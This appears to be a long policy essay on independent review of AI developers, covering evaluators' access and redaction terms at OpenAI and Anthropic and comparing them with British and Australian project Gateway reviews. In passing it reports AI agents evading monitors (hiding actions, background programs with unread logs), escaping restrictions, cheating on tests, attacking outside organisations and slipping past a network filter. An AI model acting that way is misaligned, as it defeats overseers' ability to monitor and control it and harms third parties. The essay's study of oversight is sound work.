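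A trade secret deserves some protection, because the company paid for the research and its rivals did not. But the public's interest in knowing about a danger can outweigh a company's interest in keeping a lead. Commercial and security secrecy overlap when a hostile state would copy the design, which is why it is so hard to classify architecture as one or the other. Anthropic also withholds legally privileged information from METR, such as advice from its lawyers, but this protects the company in court and has little to do with security.

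Anthropic's private estimate that AI had almost doubled the speed of its research is a borderline case. The number would help a rival or a foreign government judge how far ahead Anthropic was, and might encourage them to hurry, but they could not learn from it how to go faster. That makes it commercially sensitive at most, and it was what regulators and investors most needed to know.

An outsider can check whether a company is withholding a detail out of embarrassment by asking whether it would withhold the same detail if it were flattering. A developer that advertises its monitor's success rate when it is 95 per cent, but calls it a security secret when it falls to 73, is protecting its reputation. OpenAI has accepted a version of this principle. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models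 for deception, not to conceal data merely because it might be unfavourable.

That principle will be difficult to enforce. An unfavourable finding about a safeguard nearly always reveals something about how the safeguard fails, so a company that would like the finding removed anyway can give an honest security reason for removing it. The reviewer may suspect the company's motive but will rarely be able to prove it.

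### Publishing a finding without the secret

Reviewers can report what they found without exposing how the systems work, which makes the security argument much weaker. They have some experience of doing this, and unflattering conclusions do get published. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone in response to OpenAI's review.

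METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The monitoring test in July and August produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. Readers of the summary learned that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions, and that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, might have been able to escape its restrictions and use all of its user's permissions. Both findings are serious, and the summary doesn't include enough detail for an attacker to reproduce them. But without that detail, readers can't judge how difficult the exploits were. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose independently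 whether it had.

Reviewers can therefore usually publish their conclusions, but often not the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where a conclusion drew on non-public material, such as Anthropic's internal tests and a survey of its staff, so readers can at least see what they are taking on trust. METR did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out of its own report. For the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR read the unredacted report and covered the redactions in its findings. This second approach is more useful because someone outside the company has considered whether the secrecy was justified.

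Sometimes even a review's conclusion is risky to disclose. If reviewers discover that a company has found a very cheap way to train dangerous models, announcing this would tell everyone that such a way exists. The security argument for withholding findings is hardest to rebut in these cases, and the conclusion should probably be shared only with a restricted group, at least for a while.

### The negotiations over publication

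In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two of the unnamed sources in a Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said that in private talks on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

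The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work, which could deter any employee who wanted to speak privately. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect designs but make it harder to compare companies.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept a right to approve reports by newer evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had also seen an existing contract that let a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. If the company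 decides what is confidential, this power can come close to a veto over publication.

In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for full editorial control and for freedom to report where evaluators disagree with one another or with the company's staff. On 14 October METR also called for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

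### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

According to CNA, evaluators in the first and lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and are the only ones who need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and may publicly challenge any redactions Anthropic requires. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

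Anthropic compares METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspections.

The lower tiers work as a kind of probation. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Trusting evaluators with secrets gradually is reasonable, but it gives an evaluator that wants a higher tier a reason to avoid a dispute over its first report.

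OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and negotiated different terms with each. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will spend six weeks assessing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

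The table compares these four agreements with Anthropic's two. The company sees the full findings in every case, because it checks them for secrets.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What is off limits | What the company may redact | Must the company approve publication? | Who sees the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Matters outside that narrow scope | Anything, in effect, through its power of approval | Yes | Anthropic |
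| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Narrow categories, including the three that are off limits | No | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | No, except for some statements by staff | OpenAI |
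| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Other runs, in the first phase | Confidential information | No, once OpenAI has made its redactions | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Anything OpenAI has not agreed to share | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No, but it can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee |
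| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Not spelled out beyond a promise of "deep access" | Confidential information | No, once OpenAI has made its redactions | OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR needs no prior approval to publish, and its redaction categories are much narrower than "confidential information", which could cover almost anything a company has not announced. Goodfire's work is more like consultancy than review, since its findings mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

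### Ways to report a finding and keep the secret

One way to protect secrets without suppressing findings is to give an unredacted copy of the review to someone with authority over management. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings. The committee, which can halt a release, will know what OpenAI removed from the public version and can ask why. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. These arrangements greatly reduce the chance that managers will hide a bad finding from everyone above them, but they don't help people who distrust the whole company, including the foundation that controls it.

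Another is the reviewer's right to say publicly that a redaction mattered. Transluce can state that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. METR can describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and argue that it should have stayed. Readers who learn that a redaction seriously weakened the evidence still don't know what the evidence was. But the company will probably redact less if it expects public criticism each time it removes something without a good reason.

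Apollo's terms, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limit how it can use what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for three days, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It must either confirm it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

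This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, and it gives the public a firmer statement than an anonymous remark. But if only two engineers knew about the monitor, the request lets OpenAI narrow the source down to those two. Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for documents first and asking for attestation only when there are none.

A security weakness is a better reason to delay publishing a finding than to keep it secret. People who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the maker first, give it a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix them, and then publish. OpenAI and CAISI followed a similar order with ChatGPT Agent. They worked together on its flaws in July 2025, and OpenAI published its account that September. The delay needs a fixed end, or a company could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. Someone should also test the repair. OpenAI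 told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published.

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to make such practices routine with a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it follows it by seeking enough access to do the job, disclosing conflicts of interest, controlling its own analysis, and explaining its methods and results. Evaluators may withhold dangerous material and protected intellectual property, but the developer can't make them redact a result to conceal poor performance. They must also state whether any redaction materially affects their conclusions. That last rule is hard to reconcile with the first tier at Anthropic, where the company could in principle stop SecureBio from publishing at all.

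Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, so readers can compare its terms with those of other evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard can't deal with a company's control over future access. This matters for redactions because an evaluator who is entitled to challenge one publicly may still decide not to, for fear of not being invited back.

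### One finding in three versions

In this invented example, an AI developer called Tarn states in its published risk report that its monitoring software catches 95 per cent of forbidden actions by the AI agents working inside the company. In September, outside reviewers have agents attempt 400 forbidden actions on a test copy of Tarn's systems. The monitor catches 292, or 73 per cent. In 96 of the 108 cases it misses, the agent has started a background program with its own log, which the monitor never reads. An engineer tells the reviewers that she reported this in March and that her manager postponed the repair.

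Tarn's safety committee receives its version within a week. It contains the test results, the design of the monitor, the exact commands that reproduce the fault and an account of the March warning that leaves out the engineer's name. The reviewers recommend that agents lose access to the training code until Tarn has fixed the monitor. The committee's technical adviser needs the commands to check the repair, but the other members don't, so the reviewers put them in an annex that nobody may take out of the building. The committee can also question the manager and read his emails from March.

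The regulator's version goes out the same week. It gives the two percentages, explains that one fault causes most of the failures, mentions the March warning, and lists the exposed systems and the date by which Tarn has promised a repair. The regulator has to decide whether Tarn's risk report misled people and whether to restrict the agents in the meantime, and neither decision depends on the commands. Leaving them out keeps them from anyone who breaks into the regulator's network. An inspector who wants them can read them at Tarn's office.

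The public version waits for the repair, which takes five weeks. The reviewers repeat their 400 attempts and the monitor now catches 384, or 96 per cent. They then publish this paragraph:

> In September, Tarn's monitor caught 73 per cent of forbidden actions in our tests, whereas Tarn had reported 95 per cent. One fault caused most of the failures. Tarn has repaired it, and the monitor caught 96 per cent when we repeated the tests. We have left out a description of the fault, but this omission does not weaken our conclusions. Tarn declined to confirm when it first learned of the problem, so we cannot say whether it could have acted sooner.

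Tarn had asked the reviewers to replace the percentages with "some weaknesses, since repaired", because attackers would learn from the lower one that Tarn's monitoring was poor. That was a good argument in September, before Tarn repaired the fault, but not afterwards. If Tarn had made no repair within 90 days, the reviewers could have published the 73 per cent without mentioning background programs. Attackers would have learned that a fault existed, but so would Tarn's customers, and Tarn would already have had three months to repair it.

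The March warning is the only important fact kept from the public without a security reason, since no attacker could use it. The reviewers leave it out because they have only the engineer's word for it and Tarn won't confirm it, as could happen under terms like Apollo's. If they had found her dated report in Tarn's records, they could have published the fact without Tarn's help.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

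In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on OpenAI's approved list.

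Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams, and that METR will have a narrower scope than it proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' announcements confirm most of the restrictions the article describes.

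OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says evaluators will receive some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code and training data. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can obtain company statements about things they have learned informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but he agrees that they break Altman's promise.

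Security explains some of the restrictions better than others. Slack messages contain trade secrets and private conversations, and OpenAI is admitting four organisations at once, so more people could leak something. Yet Anthropic has similar secrets and gave METR nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. OpenAI could probably allow more access without much danger, at least to one evaluator it trusted.

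OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who will work on its premises, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to check for spies. But if OpenAI rejects someone, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the person was a security risk or because they were a critic. OpenAI could give its reasons to the Safety and Security Committee. Doing so would protect the person's privacy and make it harder to reject someone for a bad reason.

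The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model regularly deceived the people testing it, the committee would hear about it but the public would not. OpenAI may have a commercial reason for the ban, since it may want to hide what its next product can do. METR has already published conclusions based partly on internal models, including OpenAI's, in its report on four developers. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its terms, so they could replace the ban with a delay that ends when OpenAI releases the model, or after a fixed number of months if the model is still unreleased.

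## Whether reviews change the course of failing programmes

All four positions on who should read a review rest on the assumption that a bad finding can change what happens next. Governments have held Gateway reviews for about 25 years, so the public record ought to show whether it does. Universal Credit and HS2 are good first cases because auditors and inquiries later examined both in detail. Reviewers found serious problems in both programmes early on, but work continued long afterwards.

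### Universal Credit

In November 2010 the Department for Work and Pensions announced that Universal Credit would open to new claimants across the country from October 2013. The department estimated that its usual approach, settling the policy before building the systems, would take until April 2015. It therefore tried to do both at once, which no government programme of that size had done. The fullest account of what followed is *Universal Credit* (2013) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The department could not explain to the office how it had originally chosen October 2013.

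The Major Projects Authority, a forerunner of NISTA, reviewed the programme in March and November 2011. In November it told the department to work out in detail how the finished service would operate, and rated this recommendation "High" priority. The priority rose to "Critical" in May 2012 and "Urgent" in February 2013. The authority's warnings about security rose through the same three levels.

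According to its internal auditors, the department carried out most of the recommendations it received between November 2011 and April 2012. After that it fell behind, and 67 per cent of the recommendations made in 2012 were still not fully carried out by January 2013. The National Audit Office attributes this largely to the lack of a design. For instance, the department could not decide how much security claimants' transactions needed until it knew how they would use the service.

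Few people outside the programme could see this. Reviewers in mid-2012 described a "fortress" mentality among the staff and a culture of reporting good news. The department kept telling Parliament that everything was proceeding as planned, according to the Institute for Government (2013), a think tank. The Public Accounts Committee later concluded in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit report* that a lack of oversight had let the team become isolated and defensive. Spending also looked healthy, at £425 million by April 2013 against a planned £431 million. But the programme's board could not tell how much useful work the money had bought. It relied on the outside reviews to find out, and these were too infrequent for managing a programme.

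In October 2012 the Cabinet Office, which had to approve large spending on computers, issued the first firm refusal. It rejected a £55 million proposal for hardware and networks because the proposal was too elaborate and the department had no clear strategy. The department then submitted a £2 million version that would support only a pilot. The Cabinet Office could refuse because it controlled the money, and it got the plan changed much faster than the reviewers had.

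In February 2013 the authority reviewed the programme again. A group of senior Treasury and Cabinet Office officials read the findings and recommended an immediate pause. The head of the authority then led a 13-week "reset", which produced a new design and 99 recommendations. The pilot still opened in April, but at one site instead of four, and only for the simplest claims. The department gave up its plan to open nationally that October.

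By then it had spent £303 million on computer systems. It first decided to write off £34 million of the resulting assets, then raised the figure to about £40 million. It also decided to write down another £91 million over five years because it expected to replace those systems.

Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, presented all this as a success for early intervention. He told the Commons that he had ordered an independent review in 2012 because he doubted the programme's leadership, and had replaced the leaders that October (Parallel Parliament, 2013). BBC News' *Universal credit* reported his promise that the programme would be delivered "on time and in budget". The original plan was to move all claimants to Universal Credit by October 2017. NISTA (2026) lists the project to complete the move among those that finished successfully in the year to March 2026, about eight years later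 than originally planned.

The reviews probably changed the programme's course, but the reset came 15 months after the first "High" recommendation on the design. The department, however, believes it had already taken significant steps in the autumn of 2012, and that the sudden death of the programme's owner that December led to the reset. The programme had five owners in about a year, and a new owner may find it easier to admit that the old plan has failed.

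### HS2

HS2 had more reviews and a worse outcome. In its first published list of ratings, the government rated the railway Amber/Red as of September 2012, the same as Universal Credit. Reviewers had already examined it in 2011, in the report that ministers later withheld from MPs. The *Value for money study* (2025) by the Office for Value for Money, a temporary Treasury unit, reports more than five reviews and three resets since the project began. It also gives the estimates for the line from London to the West Midlands, all converted to 2019 prices.

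| Date | Estimate (£ billion) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 20.5 | First estimate by HS2 Ltd, the state company building the line |
| March 2014 | 18.6 to 31.2 | Review by Sir David Higgins |
| July 2019 | 32.3 to 34.0 | Reassessment as costs rose across the project |
| April 2020 | 35 to 45 | Business case for the main construction work |
| November 2023 | 45 to 54 | Department for Transport |
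| June 2024 | 54 to 66 | HS2 Ltd's board, before independent checks |

The best chance to stop or redesign the railway came in 2019 and 2020, before the main construction work. The government commissioned a review from Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of HS2 Ltd. He warned that the whole network might cost as much as £106 billion but recommended, on balance, that it go ahead. His deputy, Lord Berkeley, published a dissenting report. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, approved the railway in February 2020, and in April the department told HS2 Ltd to proceed.

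Later reviews found that the project had not been ready. According to the Office for Value for Money, the design was too immature, the contracts gave builders the wrong incentives, HS2 Ltd was not equipped to manage them, and the estimates of cost and time were too optimistic. A British Gate 3 review covers most of these issues. The government had plenty of advice beforehand, so a lack of reviews can't explain the decision.

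Stopping became more expensive once construction was under way. When Rishi Sunak cancelled the northern route in 2023, the government had already spent £2.3 billion on it. The remaining line was costing about £20 million a day, so even a pause for another review was expensive. The government deferred some work to stay within its annual budgets, and HS2 Ltd estimated that this would eventually add between £1.9 billion and £3.1 billion to the cost.

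In June 2025 the government published a review of HS2 by James Stewart, a former head of the Treasury's infrastructure unit. He found that political pressure to keep to a timetable had pushed the project into construction before its design was ready. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, accepted all his recommendations and told MPs that she could see no way for trains to start running by 2033 as planned. HS2's new chief executive was already working on another reset. In its 2026 report, NISTA puts HS2 in a new class of "mega projects", for which it plans more tailored oversight.

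Stewart's review was thorough and may help whoever builds the next railway, but it came five years after the HS2 decision it criticised.

### What British auditors found

These two programmes are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how reviews usually turn out. The National Audit Office has looked at the whole system several times. For *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010), it asked people involved in major projects about the reviews. Ninety-six per cent said that outside reviews added something to departments' own checks, but 68 per cent felt that the reviews had not picked up problems in time.

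By March 2009 reviewers had carried out 1,228 Gateway reviews of high-risk projects. Each review cost about £40,000 in the latest year. The reviews were compulsory, but the National Audit Office found that some projects had skipped gates. The Office of Government Commerce depended on departments' willingness to take part. Some owners thought that a team could manipulate its risk assessment to influence how much outside scrutiny the project got.

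The government responded by setting up the Major Projects Authority in 2011 with the prime minister's backing. Owners now had to carry out recommendations or formally declare why they had not. The National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012) found the reviews more exacting and departments better at providing information. The authority still couldn't stop a project or withdraw its funding. It had 40 per cent fewer staff than the unit it replaced but had to report on 160 more projects.

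The authority supported the early closure of three projects in 2010–11 and none in 2011–12, when it arranged 172 reviews. At the start of 2012, 39 of the 205 projects in the portfolio were rated Red or Amber/Red. Some of those were surely worth saving. Departments can also cancel a project without the authority's help, so three is the minimum number of closures. That is still a small number for a system whose gates are supposed to be points where a programme might stop.

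The National Audit Office did find two cases in which a review contributed to a decision to abandon a programme. One was the National Programme for IT, a plan to computerise patients' records across the English health service. The government decided to dismantle it in 2011, after a review by the authority and spending of about £6.4 billion. The auditors call the review a key factor, alongside their own published criticism and that of the Public Accounts Committee. In the other case, reviewers' strong doubts informed the energy department's decision to withdraw from its first competition to build a carbon capture plant. The department withdrew before construction began, when stopping was much cheaper.

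British officials have since drawn different lessons from HS2. In *Government's mega-projects need stronger governance*, published in March 2025, the National Audit Office wanted the Treasury and NISTA to improve gateway reviews and approvals so that ministers have robust evidence before the final go-ahead. Three months later, the Office for Value for Money complained of repeated layers of scrutiny that added delay but no value and left nobody clearly accountable. A government could address both concerns by holding fewer reviews and making the one before the big contracts harder to pass.

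In April 2026 NISTA cut the central portfolio from 189 projects to about 80 to concentrate on the hardest ones. In the last ratings before the cut, NISTA counted 29 Greens, 109 Ambers and 34 Reds. Reds made up 20 per cent of rated projects, compared with 12 per cent in 2023. NISTA attributes the latest rise mainly to healthier projects finishing and leaving the list. Some of the ratings are the project owners' own, which the list uses unless NISTA has reviewed or actively supported the project in the previous six months.

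### What Australian auditors found

Australian governments copied Gateway and had similar problems. The federal scheme also relies on agencies to assess the risk of their own projects, and these assessments help determine whether a project is reviewed at all. In 2012, the Australian National Audit Office largely approved of how the finance department ran the scheme, but wanted more assurance that the right projects were entering it.

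State auditors found worse problems in individual projects. In 2014 the Auditor-General of New South Wales examined WestConnex, a group of motorways in Sydney then expected to cost about A$15 billion. Gateway reviewers had looked at a preliminary business case that fell well short of the required standard. The reviews that should have followed did not take place, and the business case that went to ministers still had faults that those reviews should have caught.

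Victoria had made Gateway reviews compulsory for its riskiest projects, but this did not prevent the failure of the East West Link, a planned road tunnel in Melbourne. The reviews ensured that ministers had advice but could not make them delay signing. The state government signed the contract in September 2014, two months before an election that it lost, and the new government cancelled the road. The state's Auditor-General reported in 2015 that the business case had not been a sound basis for the investment, that a rush to sign before the election had driven key decisions, and that the state would lose more than A$1.1 billion.

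### The savings claimed for Gateway

Advocates of Gateway have long claimed that it saves many times what it costs. The Office of Government Commerce put the typical saving at 3 to 5 per cent of a project's cost, and other governments repeated the figure when they adopted the scheme. Any such figure depends on a guess at what projects would have cost without the reviews, and the people best placed to make that guess are often the ones who ran the review or the project.

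A percentage like this also produces impressive totals when applied to large budgets. In 2010, the 42 projects that the British government was tracking most closely were spending £10.5 billion a year. Three per cent of that is £315 million, while all the independent reviews of high-risk projects cost about £8.3 million, so each pound spent on reviews would save £38. If the true saving is 0.3 per cent, each pound saves less than £4, and nobody has data good enough to distinguish a 3 per cent saving from a 0.3 per cent one.

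The National Audit Office calculated, as an illustration, that the government would save about £500 million if reviews helped to cut the forecast overrun on major defence projects by a tenth. The one-tenth reduction was an assumption, though the arithmetic is correct. The office also said that the return on investment was difficult to calculate because reviewers did not record the costs and benefits of their work. Two years later it found that the government was still not measuring the benefit.

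Reviews are probably worth having even if they rarely rescue a failing project. This claim is much weaker than the one in the brochures, but easier to defend. The reviews cost £8.3 million a year, which they would recover if they cut spending on those 42 projects by 0.08 per cent. A single useful recommendation on a big contract could save that much.

### How programmes survive their warnings

The simplest explanation for these failures is that nothing happened to people who ignored a warning. At Universal Credit, the authority raised the priority of its design advice each time it repeated it, but the programme kept its money and its launch date until officials who controlled both stepped in. A rule that owners must explain why they have rejected a recommendation would not have helped much, because the department agreed to the advice and then didn't finish the work.

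Governments often commit themselves before the reviewers arrive. Ministers announced the date for Universal Credit four months before the authority's first review. A reviewer could tell them that the date was unrealistic, but moving it would have meant backing down in public. The Office for Value for Money finds that ministers and senior officials have an incentive to start construction before the plans are mature. *Mega drive*, a Civil Service World article on the National Audit Office's findings, reports the auditors' warning against committing to budgets and timetables too soon. AI companies face a similar temptation to promise a model to customers or investors before its training has finished.

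Reviewers can also be misled by the evidence. *Over-optimism in government projects* (National Audit Office, 2013) called unrealistic expectations a "particularly persistent" problem. An agency that wants approval for a railway has a reason to underestimate its cost, and it usually knows more about the railway than anyone who might object. The cost estimate for HS2 roughly tripled in 12 years. The Major Projects Authority could do little about such figures because it often relied on the business case without analysing the detail behind it. Reviewers with four days and no figures of their own will probably repeat some of the optimism in the agency's estimates.

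A programme can also avoid trouble through the timing of its reviews. WestConnex had its Gateway review when the business case was a rough draft and criticism was easy to accept, but had none when the case was about to go to ministers. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a team under pressure will drop whatever seems optional, and a review close to a deadline is the most likely to cause a delay.

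People can also treat a favourable review as a guarantee. In April 2012 Universal Credit's internal auditors reported that the department had strengthened the programme's governance. In September they found a significant gap in it. Both reports may have been right, because the auditors first judged a new structure soon after it was set up and later saw how it worked in practice. Anyone who relied on the April report alone would have missed the programme's worst months. A finding about an AI model's checkpoint could go out of date faster, perhaps within a few more weeks of training.

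HS2's 2020 approval is more like Norway's ship tunnel, because ministers had seen the high cost estimate and the dissent and still chose to build. Reviews could prevent such decisions only if somebody had the power to overrule ministers, and few democracies would want to grant that power for a railway.

### The failures that nobody saw

Defenders of Gateway reply that this record is bound to look bad. When a review works, the owner fixes the procurement plan, the project opens on time, and no auditor writes a report about it, so the reviews available to study are the ones that failed. Preparing for a review can also help, because a team that has to explain its plan to outsiders may notice flaws before they do. The National Audit Office found that people in major projects valued reviews partly for this reason.

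This is a fair point, so Universal Credit and HS2 can't be used to show that reviews are useless. But it isn't evidence that reviews work, because defenders of a scheme that never prevented anything could say the same. They need evidence that would look different if reviews didn't work.

Improved ratings are not enough to show that reviews change a project's course. NISTA reports that 18 projects moved from Amber to Green in its latest year and one from Red to Green. Some may have improved because of a review. But projects become more certain as they near completion, and a project that had an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, regardless of what reviewers recommend. Like the Norwegian and American cost records, these figures lack a comparison with similar projects that were not reviewed.

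The change to the British portfolio in April 2026 offers a rare chance to test whether reviews improve outcomes. As at Norway's cost threshold, researchers could compare projects that only just stayed in with similar ones that only just left, and follow their costs, delays and cancellations for several years. The comparison would be imperfect, because departments will still review their own projects and NISTA presumably kept the ones it was most worried about. It would still be much better evidence than reviewers' own estimates of the money they have saved.

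Researchers would need each project's budget and timetable from before its first review, and a list of every recommendation, with the date it was carried out and who checked that it was. The government should also record each time reviewers advised a programme to stop or wait, and what the programme did next. NISTA probably already holds much of this information. All major projects must be evaluated, according to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), so information about results should slowly accumulate too.

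An easier test is whether Red ratings predict overruns. If projects rated Red in their second year overran no more often than those rated Green, it would be hard to believe that the reviewers knew which projects needed help. The reverse result would be less decisive, since a Red rating that leads to a rescue will look wrong afterwards. NISTA already uses its portfolio data to flag projects that may be about to turn Red, and it could publish how often those flags were right.

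### The AI stoppages of 2026

AI developers stopped work several times in 2026, something few of the programmes above did. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's second pause that September, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

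| What stopped | What came before it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning of its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests | Anthropic |
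| In September OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools | On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given | OpenAI |

Something an agent had done triggered OpenAI's September pause, but exactly what is slightly uncertain. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, links the pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

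No published account attributes any of these decisions to an outside milestone review. METR and Redwood Research were investigating an accident that had already happened, the Hugging Face attack, and they published their reports on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its pause. The closest thing to a stage gate was a threshold that OpenAI's own staff set and assessed, the "critical" level of danger in the company's safety framework. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

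The companies acted much faster than the Department for Work and Pensions. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack, and it paused training within a month. Acting was easier for OpenAI than for the department because the people who learned of the problem also controlled the computers. A training run can also stop for two weeks and restart from a checkpoint, whereas HS2 had to keep paying its builders. It was also obvious to OpenAI's managers that a break-in at another company was serious, while the missing design for Universal Credit only became a visible failure as the launch date approached.

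That is a reason for some optimism about AI developers, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a reviewer's warning. All but one of these stoppages came after an agent had acted outside its permitted limits, often at the expense of another organisation. A milestone review is supposed to produce a warning before that point, when the evidence is less dramatic and the launch date is just as close. Reviewers who had visited in June might have asked OpenAI to prove that its test environment was sealed. OpenAI might have spent two weeks checking, or it might have deferred the recommendation.

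GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case because OpenAI held back a product after a bad test result, before any public release. But it did so without an outside review, and just after a summer of incidents had made caution easier to justify to investors and customers. Holding back a product after a similar result would be harder in a year with few incidents and with a rival about to release a better model.

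## Whether reviewers know enough and are independent enough

OpenAI's own staff ran the tests that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. To make the same finding, outside reviewers would have needed access to the model, time to test it and the skill to understand the results. They would also have had to report their finding to a company that decides whether to invite them back.

### Access, time and skill

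A reviewer who gets a model to plan a working cyberattack has shown that the model can plan one. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, its safeguards may have blocked the request, or the reviewer may have asked in the wrong way. Deeper access makes reviewers less likely to miss a danger, an error evaluators call a false negative.

The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, reviewers question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. AL2 adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability of each possible next word, so reviewers can see that it came close to a dangerous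 answer without asking thousands of times in the hope of catching one. At AL3, they can examine everything inside the model and train it further, for instance to find out what someone who stole it could train it to do.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of a whole company. The levels depend on how much the auditors must take on trust. The table combines the two scales, and much of its last two columns is inferred from the definitions.

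| Level | What reviewers have | What they could conclude | What they could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | The model has a dangerous ability that they brought out | The model lacks an ability that they failed to bring out |
| AL2 | Some of the model's inner workings, and substantial information about its training and safeguards | How likely some rare answers are, and where the company's own tests have gaps | What the model could do after further training |
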